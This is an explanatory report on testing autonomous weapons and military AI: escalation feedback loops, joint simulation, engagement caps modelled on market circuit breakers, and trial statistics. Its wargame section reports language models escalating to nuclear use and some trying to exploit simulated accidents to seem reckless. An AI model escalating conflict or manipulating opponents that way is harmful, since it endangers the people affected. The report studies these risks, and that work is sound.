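Suppose an automated battery fires at something harmless. If each engagement triggers 0.5 automated responses on average (a loop gain of 0.5), the exchange ends after about two engagements, including the first. At a loop gain of 0.9, it ends after about ten. Above 1, it may continue until the weapons run out or somebody stops it.

Even with a gain above 1, some exchanges end by chance because the first few engagements happen to draw no response. Suppose that responses are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of random events. For a gain g, the probability q that the exchange dies out by itself is the smallest solution of:

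q = exp(g × (q − 1))

For a gain of 1.2, q is 69%. Testers who ran such a scenario five times would have a 15% chance of seeing every exchange die out, and might then wrongly conclude that the systems were safe together. With ten runs, the chance of seeing every exchange die out is about 2%.

Between two countries, the loop passes through both sides' software. Call the testers' side Blue and the opponent Red. Let a be the average number of Red responses to each Blue engagement, and b the average number of Blue responses to each Red engagement. One Blue engagement then leads to a × b further Blue engagements after a full round, so the exchange dies out if a × b is below 1. The expected total after one false Blue engagement, counting both sides, is:

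(1 + a) / (1 − a × b)

The table gives this total for two settings of Blue's software. All the numbers are invented.

| Red responses per Blue engagement (a) | Total if Blue's b is 0.8 | Total if Blue's b is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 1.5 | No limit | 6.3 |
| 2 | No limit | 15 |

With the higher setting, the exchange grows without limit if Red's average is above 1.25. Halving Blue's responses raises that threshold to 2.5, and Blue can do this without knowing anything about Red's software. But Blue may then respond too little to a real attack.

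The time people have to intervene depends on how quickly the systems respond, as well as on the loop gain. With a gain of 2 and ten seconds between each engagement and the responses to it, one false engagement becomes 127 in a minute. If each response takes ten minutes, the same growth takes an hour, which is probably long enough for someone to intervene by telephone.

### Running the systems together

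Replaying recorded data can't reveal a feedback loop between weapons, just as it can't reveal one between trading programs. Testers need a joint simulation, which connects the software of several systems to one simulated world. When one system fires, moves or switches on a radar, the others' simulated sensors have to pick it up.

It makes sense to begin with systems from the testers' own side and its allies, because the software for those systems is available. Friendly units can set each other off, as in the clash between the F-16 and the Patriot. Testers can then add Red's systems, using the best available guess at their software.

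They run each scenario without faults first, then repeat it with the same starting conditions and random numbers but add one fault. Engineers call this fault injection. Useful faults include:

- a false track, such as a missile on the radar that doesn't exist
- a real aircraft with the wrong identity
- one launch that two sensors report as two
- data that arrive late
- a broken link to headquarters

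A false track is a realistic fault. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. According to Scharre, the battery was responding to a missile that didn't exist, and electromagnetic interference had probably made it appear on the radar. US Central Command's account differs from his.

Late data can cause an error even if every report is true. Suppose Blue's northern battery fires by mistake and Red fires back. If the report of Red's shot reaches Blue's southern battery before the report of the northern battery's shot, the southern battery's software will classify Red's shot as an unprovoked attack. Two Blue batteries may also fire at the same target because neither has yet received a report of the other's shot, which makes Blue's reaction look twice as large to Red.

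To calculate the loop gain, testers have to know what caused each shot. Each system should log the input that triggered the shot, so that testers can trace it to an earlier engagement. The gain is the number of direct responses divided by the number of engagements that could have drawn one. Testers should leave out engagements too close to the end of the run to draw a response. If a neural network made the decision, testers may not be able to find the cause in the log. They can then remove one engagement, rerun the scenario, and count the later shots that disappear. This count includes indirect responses, so it will be higher than the number of direct ones.

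Testers also need to measure how much time a person has to act. Suppose that in one run, Blue fires at a false track after 4 seconds, Red returns fire at 9 seconds, and Blue's software launches a larger attack at 100 seconds. A Blue officer needs 20 seconds to notice the exchange, 50 to work out that the track was false and 15 to get a stop order through. The order takes effect at 85 seconds, too late to stop the first shots but 15 seconds before the larger attack. If the officer's data arrive 20 seconds late, the order takes effect at 105 seconds, 5 seconds after the larger attack begins. Testers should time real officers under realistic stress, because designers are likely to underestimate these times.

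The simulation should include a crisis as well as an ordinary day. In a crisis, units move closer together, more of them switch to automatic mode, and commanders expect an attack. Measuring loop gain only with widely spaced units at low readiness could be as misleading as testing trading programs only on a calm day in 2010.

### The missing opponent

The main limit of joint simulation is that Red's software is unavailable. Altmann and Sauer think no state would let inspectors examine the software in its weapons, and point out that a state could change it back within minutes of an inspection.

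Testers therefore have to test against many possible opponents. They can vary how much evidence Red's software needs before it fires, how long it waits, how many shots it fires, and whether it aims at the incoming weapon or at the launcher. Captured equipment and past behaviour can narrow the range. The team playing Red should also search for the reactions that cause the longest exchanges, because a real enemy may try to provoke Blue's software deliberately.

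Testing such interactions beforehand can reveal problems, though Altmann and Sauer claim that it can't be done. If the exchange grows out of control with a plausible version of Red, Blue has found a problem it can fix. But they are right that no test can rule out a cascade, since Red may have software that nobody on Blue's side imagined.

States could reduce the guesswork by sharing some information about the AI-enabled military systems they deploy. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes a forum for this, an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. A state could explain how its patrol drones behave near foreign ships without handing over any code. It would probably say less about how its weapons decide to fire, because an enemy could use that information to trick the weapons.

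### RAND's war game

RAND used a war game, in which people play out a conflict to see where their decisions lead, to study how AI might affect deterrence. In the game's scenario, China was the dominant power in East Asia, and the US, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All of them had autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, who led the study, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the question was whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if decisions happen at machine speed.

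In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's move-by-move account, the US and Japan held an exercise with their ships' missile defences in fully autonomous mode, and China only watched. China's AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. The US and Japan sent aircraft to hunt submarines, and China shot down the uncrewed ones. The US and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, and China launched a full-scale missile attack on their fleets. Wong says the first human deaths "really raised the temperature".

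RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. From the moves in the foundation's account, misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much. The Americans couldn't interpret the AI's blockade, and China may have thought that attacks on uncrewed craft carried little risk. The US and Japan sank the submarine after deciding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable, which doesn't look like a reaction too fast for people to stop. Players also signalled resolve by changing how autonomous their systems were, which is a way people could give up control themselves.

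RAND calls its study exploratory, and other players might have acted differently. As War on the Rocks notes, games that people play only once or twice are valuable partly because they show how and why players make their decisions. RAND's game is therefore a good source of scenarios for a joint simulation, but it can't show how likely escalation is.

### Language models as leaders

Researchers can run more wargames by replacing the human players with language models. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios, though this result is now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced those tested. In 2025, Drinkall ran 90 crisis simulations with three models to study which targets they chose, and all three sometimes attacked civilian objects.

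Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

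Both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals in 95% of the games. Using the weapons was less common:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of its game against itself, so these percentages mean 32 of the 42 sides used tactical nuclear weapons. At least 16 of the 21 games must therefore have included tactical nuclear use. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time, and no model chose any of the eight concessions on the list.

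The accidents, which resemble fault injection, occurred in 86% of games and account for both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident rule raised each to the maximum. Some models also tried to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that the opponent would now think them reckless.

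These games don't measure how real governments would behave. Payne gave the models fictional leaders to play, one of whom liked taking risks, and the models had nothing to lose. With only six games per pair, one or two unusual games could change the results a lot. War on the Rocks argues that researchers need to calibrate both the AI players and the games before the results can be more than anecdotes, and Payne says that researchers have to check simulations against known patterns of human reasoning.

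The games also can't show whether weapons would set each other off at machine speed. The models wrote about 780,000 words over 329 turns, or nearly 1,200 words per side per turn, and the game waited for both to finish. An automatic air-defence system reacts to a radar track within seconds, without writing out its reasoning. Payne's games test a model's judgement when it plays a leader, which matters if armed forces want its advice in a crisis. Measuring loop gain requires running the weapons' control software in real time.

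The most useful result for anyone testing a model as an adviser is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't be sure that the deadline alone caused the difference. But a tester who had run only the games without deadlines would have thought the model cautious.

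## Setting limits that act before people can

Joint simulations can't rule out a cascade because testers have to guess at the enemy's software, so designers also need limits that slow or stop a system before anyone has worked out what is going wrong. US stock exchanges have used such limits on individual shares since the 2010 flash crash, and some have failed in instructive ways.

### Price bands and halts

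In June 2010, US exchanges began to pause trading in a share for at least five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017), a paper by two SEC economists, explains that this rule reacted only after a trade outside the limit had happened. A single mistaken trade could therefore stop trading in a healthy share. In 2013 the exchanges began to replace the rule with price bands, which block trades outside the limit before they happen.

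Each band surrounds a reference price, the average price of trades over the last five minutes. The reference price updates only when that average has moved by at least 1%. At the time of the study, the band extended 5% either side of the reference price for most large companies' shares and 10% for most other shares. Exchanges doubled these percentages at the start and end of the day, when prices normally move more.

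Suppose a share has a reference price of $100 and a 5% band, so nobody can trade it below $95. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $95 and all buyers are bidding less, the share enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds. Trading continues normally if buyers take all the offers at $95 or sellers cancel them within that time. Otherwise, the exchange pauses trading for five minutes, then reopens it with an auction.

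The 15-second wait prevents many needless pauses. In the summer of 2014, less-traded shares and funds each averaged about two limit states a day but only 0.004 pauses, roughly 500 limit states for every pause. Many limit states seem to have come from bad reference prices rather than real trouble.

The bands limit how fast a price can fall, but not how far. If a share drops steadily from $100 to $80 over 20 minutes, the reference price, which is a five-minute average, stays only about $2.50 above the current price, so the share never reaches its lower band.

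A separate rule covers falls in the market as a whole. If the S&P 500 index drops 7% below the previous day's close, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% it ends for the day. The 7% halt occurred four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Order checks and testing duties

SEC Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) also requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange and reject any that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or look like duplicates. Brokers must keep direct and exclusive control of their financial checks, so a customer can't loosen them to suit its own trading program. They must review the checks every year, and their chief executives must certify them. Knight Capital was subject to this rule when its faulty router made 4 million trades, so legally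 requiring such checks doesn't ensure that they work.

The European Union has more detailed rules, usually called RTS 6. The adopted version, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), requires a trading firm to set limits, including on the number and value of orders, before it deploys an algorithm. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its waiting orders. To use it selectively, staff have to know which algorithm sent each order. Another control disables the trading system after an automated strategy has run a set number of times, until a designated staff member turns it back on.

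Firms must stress-test their systems every year, away from the live market. They test with twice the highest number of messages they sent and received in the past six months, and with twice their highest trading volume over the same period. A firm therefore gets an easier test after a quiet six months.

### Whether market limits work

Moise and Flaherty found no consensus in earlier research. One study of US markets from 2009 to 2012 found that pausing trading in single shares made extreme price moves rarer but also made prices somewhat less accurate. A study of Tokyo's stock market found that daily price limits didn't reduce volatility and pushed some trading into the next day. In Moise and Flaherty's own data, prices tended to return to the old band after a pause. This is consistent with pauses being useful, but prices might have recovered without them.

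Limits can also change behaviour before they take effect. A study of the market-wide halt of 27 October 1997 found that people traded faster as the halt approached, probably because they feared being locked into their positions. Economists call this the magnet effect. The study covers only one afternoon, though some laboratory experiments have produced the same effect. Weapon crews might likewise fire early if they expect a limit to stop them.

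The hardest test of the new rules came on 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy set off heavy selling. The SEC staff's account, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, describes a severe shortage of buy and sell orders at the opening. The number of shares on offer near the current price was more than 70% below its normal morning level for the largest companies and more than 90% below it for exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that trade like shares.

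The price bands produced 1,278 pauses that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, or about three each. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but they can't do this safely when trading in the fund or those shares has stopped. A pause in one can therefore drive buyers away from the other. A critic quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* said that the five-minute pauses were sometimes too short for prices to settle, so some funds were soon paused again.

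The pauses probably weren't the whole cause. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly, even though all the Nasdaq shares had opened on time, and 80% of exchange-traded products had no pause. Nobody can test whether the morning would have gone better without the bands.

The market-wide halt had a clearer fault, which was that it relied on an index containing out-of-date prices. The most traded fund that follows the S&P 500 fell 7.8%, but the official index fell only 5.2%, so it never reached the 7% fall that triggers the halt. Many shares hadn't yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange, and the index still used their closing prices from Friday. If half of an index by value is stuck at old prices and the other half has fallen 8%, the index shows a fall of only 4%.

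### Military limits

The closest military equivalent to an order limit is a cap on engagements per minute. It has to be separate from the software it limits, as a broker's checks are separate from its customers' programs, so that a faulty model or an update can't change it. A cap can't prevent the first wrong shot, so it would not have saved the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in a single engagement in 2003.

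Area and time limits confine a weapon to places and periods where a commander has reason to expect targets and few civilians. US policy requires an autonomous weapon to break off or get operator input if it can't finish within the intended area and period. But a weapon can stay within an area limit only if it can track its position. A drone flying at 30 metres per second that loses all navigation could be 1.8 km from its last known position after a minute. It should stop attacking as soon as it might have crossed the boundary.

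Another safeguard is to require two sensors to agree before the system fires. If each wrongly flags 2% of harmless objects, and their errors are independent, both will flag the same object only 0.04% of the time. The system will also miss more targets, since two sensors that each detect 90% of targets will both detect only 81%. The gain is much smaller if the errors have a common cause. If fog causes both sensors to wrongly flag the same 1% of harmless objects, the joint false-alarm rate is about 1%, roughly 25 times as high. A camera and a radar are less likely to fail for the same reason, so they are a better check than two cameras.

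When data are missing or contradictory, the system needs a safe default. A drone looking for vehicles can hold its fire and go home. A ship's gun has no equally safe option while a missile may be approaching, so its designers might let it keep tracking but require the crew to approve each shot. The default must not treat missing data as good news, which is what happened with the S&P index in 2015. If a battery stops reporting its shots, the software that counts them should record the number as unknown, not zero.

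Designers also have to decide how a limit ends. Market pauses expire by themselves, while the European control on repeated strategies keeps the system off until someone restarts it. For attacks, requiring a person to lift the limit is safer, because the fault may still be there five minutes later. Air defence crews may need a way to lift it within seconds.

### Sizing a cap

Suppose a system makes 20 engagements a minute, 2% of them are wrong, and a person needs three minutes to notice the errors. The system will make an average of 20 × 3 × 0.02 = 1.2 wrong engagements in that time. A cap of 5 engagements a minute lowers the average to 0.3. If the errors are independent, the cap also lowers the chance of at least one wrong engagement from 70% to 26%.

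But the cap also blocks 45 engagements, about 44 of which would have been right. Suppose missiles arrive at 20 a minute for three minutes, each engagement stops a missile nine times out of ten, and missiles that the cap lets through can't be engaged later.

| Three minutes of operation | No cap | Cap of 5 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 60 | 15 |
| Wrong engagements at a 2% error rate | 1.2 | 0.3 |
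| Wrong engagements if a fault makes them all wrong | 60 | 15 |
| Missiles that get through in an attack by 60 | 6 | 46.5 |

If a wrong engagement is nine times as bad as a missed target, the cap is worthwhile only when more than 10% of the engagements it blocks would have been wrong. If the figure is 2%, the cap does more harm than good against missiles. It makes more sense against parked vehicles, where an attack can usually wait, and as protection against a fault that raises the error rate far above anything seen in testing.

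Some changes leave fewer missiles unengaged than a tight cap does. If an alarm lets a person stop the system after one minute instead of three, wrong engagements fall to an average of 0.4 without any cap. Alternatively, an officer could lift the cap once an attack is confirmed. If that takes 30 seconds, 7 or 8 of the 60 missiles go unengaged instead of 45. But an officer with only 30 seconds to decide might also lift the cap during a false alarm.

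### A circuit breaker for both sides

*Preventing a flash war*, a paper from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, proposes a limit that would cover every side in a conflict. The paper, which has a serving US Army officer among its three authors, suggests an "escalation metric" based on signs such as more combatants, new fronts and a wider range of weapons. Treaties would require all military AI systems to contain a circuit breaker linked to this metric. If the fighting escalated too fast, the breaker would pause or scale back offensive action by autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. Surveillance would keep running so that commanders could see what was happening.

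The proposal deals sensibly with what should stop and what should continue, but its metric would probably be too slow for a flash war. New fronts and extra combatants take hours or days to appear, while two drone swarms could destroy each other within a minute. Counting launches would be faster, but each army would see different launches, so one side's breaker might trip while the other kept firing. The proposal cites the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent, but that organisation's inspectors check samples and stockpiles, not software that a state can quickly change back.

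The paper acknowledges that markets have an exchange that can halt everyone and battlefields don't. This is a strong objection to a shared circuit breaker but a weaker one to caps that one side adopts alone. If Red answers every Blue engagement with two of its own and Blue's cap is 5 a minute, the two sides together can't exceed about 15 a minute, however fast Blue's software would otherwise respond. In the earlier example, an uncapped exchange reached 127 in a minute. Blue's cap limits only the fire Red returns in response to Blue's, and it won't stop Red if Red has decided to attack.

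An enemy could also trip a limit on purpose. With a cap of 5 a minute, Red could send five cheap decoys at the start of each minute and its missiles just afterwards. Blue can make this harder by keeping the cap secret, varying it, and giving each battery its own cap so that decoys in one place don't stop the whole coast from firing. These measures don't fully solve the problem, because Red can learn much about the caps by watching how Blue responds to probes. The team that plays the enemy in tests should therefore try to exhaust the caps.

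The Penn authors accept that a pause might cause short-term defeats for a defender, but think this is better than a wider war. People under missile attack may reasonably disagree. Capping different actions separately would answer their objection better. Missiles have no crew, so a loose cap on shooting them down may be enough, with a much tighter cap on fire at crewed aircraft or at launchers in another country. The tighter cap would restrict the shots most likely to provoke a response. However, this depends on the system telling missiles from aircraft, and in 2003 the Patriot mistook aircraft for missiles.

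### Communication between opponents

Caps can slow an exchange enough for the two sides to talk, if they have a way to communicate. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the US and China would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The announcement didn't specify when the channel would start, which incidents would count, or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

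Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to deal mainly with events such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

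Progress has been modest. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish the channel and that the leaders' next meeting would advance the wider AI dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether the channel has begun to operate or whether it would cover a drone or missile battery that fired by mistake.

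Military channels may matter more for that. The Chinese and US armed forces held talks on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and on maritime safety in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. The maritime talks rest on a 1998 agreement, but UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* says they stopped in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024. Armed forces therefore can't count on a channel in the crises when they most need it, so their own limits have to work without an answer from the other side.

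### Testing the limits

Testers should trip each limit deliberately. They can connect the complete system with its weapons disabled, feed it enough false tracks to exceed the cap, and count the firing commands it issues. The count may exceed the cap. Suppose four batteries share a cap of 5 engagements a minute, each can fire every five seconds, and each battery's count takes ten seconds to reach the others. Each battery can fire at the start and again five seconds later, making eight engagements in total before any battery receives another's count.

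Testers should also try to stay just under the limit. A system that fires four times a minute for an hour makes 240 engagements without reaching a cap of five a minute, much as a share can lose a fifth of its value without reaching its price band. A per-minute cap therefore needs a second limit on total engagements, after which a person has to decide whether to continue.

Testers should next overload the system, starting from the largest attack that intelligence officers consider plausible and adding decoys, debris and duplicate reports. The European rule of doubling the six-month peak is a poor guide for an air-defence system, because six months of peace may contain no attack. Under this load, testers should measure how long an alarm takes to reach the crew and how long a stop order takes to reach the weapons. For comparison, European trading firms have to generate alerts within five seconds.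 If a stop order that normally takes 2 seconds takes 32 under load, the extra 30 seconds allow a system firing 20 times a minute to make ten more engagements.

The limit also needs to be tested with faulty data. Testers can freeze one battery's reports, delay another's and make two sensors contradict each other, then check that the safe default takes over. The market-wide trading halt that failed to trigger in 2015 would have passed a test with perfect data.

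After the limit trips, testers should check which systems still run. The crew still needs radar, identification signals and contact with neighbouring units. A careless shutdown can also create new dangers. For example, some missiles depend on ground radar for guidance, so cutting the radar's power in mid-flight would leave a live missile unguided. European trading firms must likewise be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market.

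Testers should also check how the software restarts after a pause. If it has kept a queue of targets, it may fire at all of them the moment an officer lifts the limit, even though some have moved or turned out to be friendly. The software should discard the queue and check each target again. Testers should also see whether they can reach an officer with the authority to lift the limit at three in the morning, just as trading firms have to test their own emergency contacts. They should repeat all these tests after every software update, which Knight did not do.

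## Deciding whether to field the system and watching it afterwards

A test record without failures is weaker evidence for fielding a system than it looks. A system that fails on 3% of missions still has nearly a 5% chance of completing 100 test missions without a failure.

### How many trials are enough

If a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, testers commonly rule out any failure rate for which that chance is 5% or less. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n. Ruling out a failure rate of 10% takes 29 trials without a failure, ruling out 1% takes 299, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995.

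One failure raises the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below 1% from 299 to 473, and two failures raise it to 628. Testers should decide before they start how many failures they will allow, because a developer who restarts the count after each failure can eventually pass by luck. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing one series of 299 trials, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. Restarting makes sense after the developer has fixed the fault, as long as the testers also report the series that failed.

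A test with the minimum number of trials allows no failures, so good systems will often not pass it. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would fail at least once in 299 trials 78% of the time. Planners who want such a system to pass need to pay for more trials and allow a few failures.

The acceptable failure rate depends on how often units will use the system and how much harm a failure does. Suppose a navy expects an automatic gun to make 200 engagements a year and will tolerate one wrong engagement in ten years. That is one in 2,000, or 0.05%, and ruling out a higher rate takes 5,990 trials without a failure. The drone in the earlier example had 4,096 combinations of conditions. Showing a failure rate below 1% in every one of them would take about 1.2 million trials, which no armed force will run.

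### Managing with fewer trials

The simplest way to reduce testing is to narrow the permitted use. Suppose commanders may use the drone only at two of the four angles and two of the four ranges, in clear weather or rain, over open ground or woodland, and without jamming. All four target states still need testing because the enemy chooses them. That leaves 64 combinations, and ruling out a 5% failure rate in each takes 59 × 64 = 3,776 trials without a failure. The restriction needs more than a line in the manual to enforce it, though, because someone under pressure will use the drone in fog if the software still works there.

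Testers can also draw trials at random from the permitted conditions, in proportion to how often each occurs. Then 299 trials without a failure are enough to show that the average failure rate is below 1%. But a condition that occurs in 1% of missions could cause a failure every time without pushing the average above 1%, so testers should add trials where they think failure is most likely.

Extra trials in hard conditions help find faults but do little to show that the average failure rate is low. Suppose hard conditions make up 5% of missions, and testers see 10 failures in 200 trials in hard conditions and none in 100 trials in easy ones. The hard conditions add about 0.05 × 5% = 0.25 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The easy conditions could still add as much as 0.95 × 3%, or about 2.8 points, because 100 trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate just under 3%.

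Simulation replaces fewer field trials than its supporters tend to suggest. Every real failure is either one the simulator predicted or a disagreement between the simulator and the field, so the real failure rate can't exceed the simulated rate plus the rate of disagreement. Suppose a system fails in 0.1% of simulated missions. Testers repeat 59 of the missions in the field, chosen at random, and the system succeeds every time, as predicted. They have shown that disagreements occur less than 5% of the time, so the real failure rate is below 5.1%. But 59 successful field missions would have shown that the failure rate was below 5% without any simulator. Simulation reduces the number of field trials only if testers have other reasons to trust it, such as separate checks of how it models fog and radar echoes. It is more dependable for choosing which field trials to run.

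Fielding in stages lets a force collect evidence while a failure can still do little harm. A unit can first run the software in the background, where nobody acts on its answers. Analysts can then see its recommendations, and later the unit can use it against parked vehicles far from any town. A team that can verify 50 answers a day will have 300 in six days. But answers from one place in one week are far from independent, so the unit should run the software at different sites and in different seasons before using it more widely.

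Early trials should take place where failures do little harm. In a US Navy trial off California in May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats running software from the defence company Anduril rejected their inputs and stalled, as the Wall Street Journal reported that November. Anduril replied that finding failures is what tests are for. That is fair, since a stalled boat does much less harm in a trial than in a war. But the failure is useful only if the programme delays fielding the system until someone has found the cause, fixed it and repeated the trial. Stopping may be a safe default in open water, but it is a hazard in a shipping lane. Testers also shouldn't count a dozen boats as a dozen trials. If one fault stopped them all, the Navy saw one failure. Likewise, a dozen boats succeeding together on one morning is much weaker evidence than success in twelve separate trials.

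### What US rules require

The main US rule for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon rewrote in January 2023. It requires realistic developmental and operational testing to show that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. If the system changes, including through machine learning, it has to go through testing again. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive doesn't set a maximum failure rate or a number of trials, so each programme has to choose and defend its own.

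The directive covers weapons, not software that only recommends targets. A decision-support platform such as Maven therefore falls largely outside it, even though people use its output to choose what to bomb.

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes who tests US weapons. Contractors and the government both run developmental tests, which give feedback on a design before initial production or deployment. Only the government runs operational tests, which assess whether a system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. By law, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve the operational test plans of major weapon programmes. In December 2024 the director's office issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

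Other Pentagon guidance on AI is less binding. A 2021 memo listed six tenets of "Responsible AI", including verification and real-time monitoring. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Alissa Czyz, who directed a later GAO review, pointed out that it is a memo and not a department instruction. The guidance may also be changing. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the Pentagon, in its January 2026 AI strategy, told its AI office to align existing AI policy with the strategy. A tester should check which version of each rule is in force before relying on it.

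### Fewer testers and shorter deadlines

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to cut its civilian staff and drop any function that was redundant or not required by law. War on the Rocks reports that he cut the staff roughly in half and gave the office seven days to comply, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. According to GAO, a November 2025 memorandum then directed the department to reduce test oversight and streamline testing requirements.

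The January 2026 strategy required the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, within 30 days of their release. It also set up a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 repeated the one-month target and named assurance, making sure that AI is reliable, robust and controllable, as one of its four pillars. But according to War on the Rocks, it didn't make any office responsible for assurance or direct any funding to it. The memorandum did order standard testing methods and a reserve corps of outside experts.

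Thirty days is sometimes enough. Testers who already have a bank of cases can run a language model through thousands of them in a day, and the exercise with planted errors described earlier takes about five days. But field trials on 299 separate occasions would mean running about ten a day, which is unlikely. All of these tests need people to prepare the cases, run the exercises and interpret the results. The deadline would be much easier to defend if the department had added testers when it shortened the time.

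Weapon programmes also blame testing for delays that begin elsewhere. GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability. Programmes often attribute delays to problems found in testing, but GAO believes many of them started from optimistic assumptions, which testing revealed. Leading companies involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, collect users' opinions throughout and use digital twins (virtual copies of a product). Pentagon policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked these practices.

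The department fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, the rejected recommendation was for the Navy to write continuing input from end users into its test plans. The Navy said its policy already directed programmes to work with fleet operators. If GAO is right about the cause of the delays, testing earlier would save more time than testing less. GAO finished its draft before the November 2025 memorandum, so it didn't assess whether those changes would help.

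A second GAO review covers AI directly. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, which came out on 14 October 2026, the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one project each, including systems for automatic target recognition. EconoTimes gives the answers in most detail:

| Question about the project | Answers from the ten officials |
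|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 didn't know |
| Do any of its requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 said none did |

The four offices that hadn't identified any operational risks are more worrying than the six that had, because every system used in war has such risks and the six were probably doing their job. The three that didn't know about monitoring are also a concern, though Czyz cautioned, according to KJZZ, that some projects were at an early stage. GAO ran the survey in the summer of 2025 and warned that one can't tell from ten projects how common these problems are across the department.

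The staffing figures cover the whole department. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division in charge of Responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan, 29 were unfinished in April. The council through which offices were meant to share solutions didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four offices told GAO they had problems in that period that more collaboration could have eased. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter for the council and address the staffing, but KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October.

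### The case for speed and the case for testing

Hegseth argued in January 2026 that moving too slowly on military AI is a greater risk to US security than imperfect alignment. The argument deserves a serious answer, because soldiers and civilians can die while a useful system waits for tests. Human analysts also make mistakes, so the fair comparison is with the method that the system would replace, not with perfection. (The last public figures for Maven put it well below the analysts on that comparison, but they are from 2024.)

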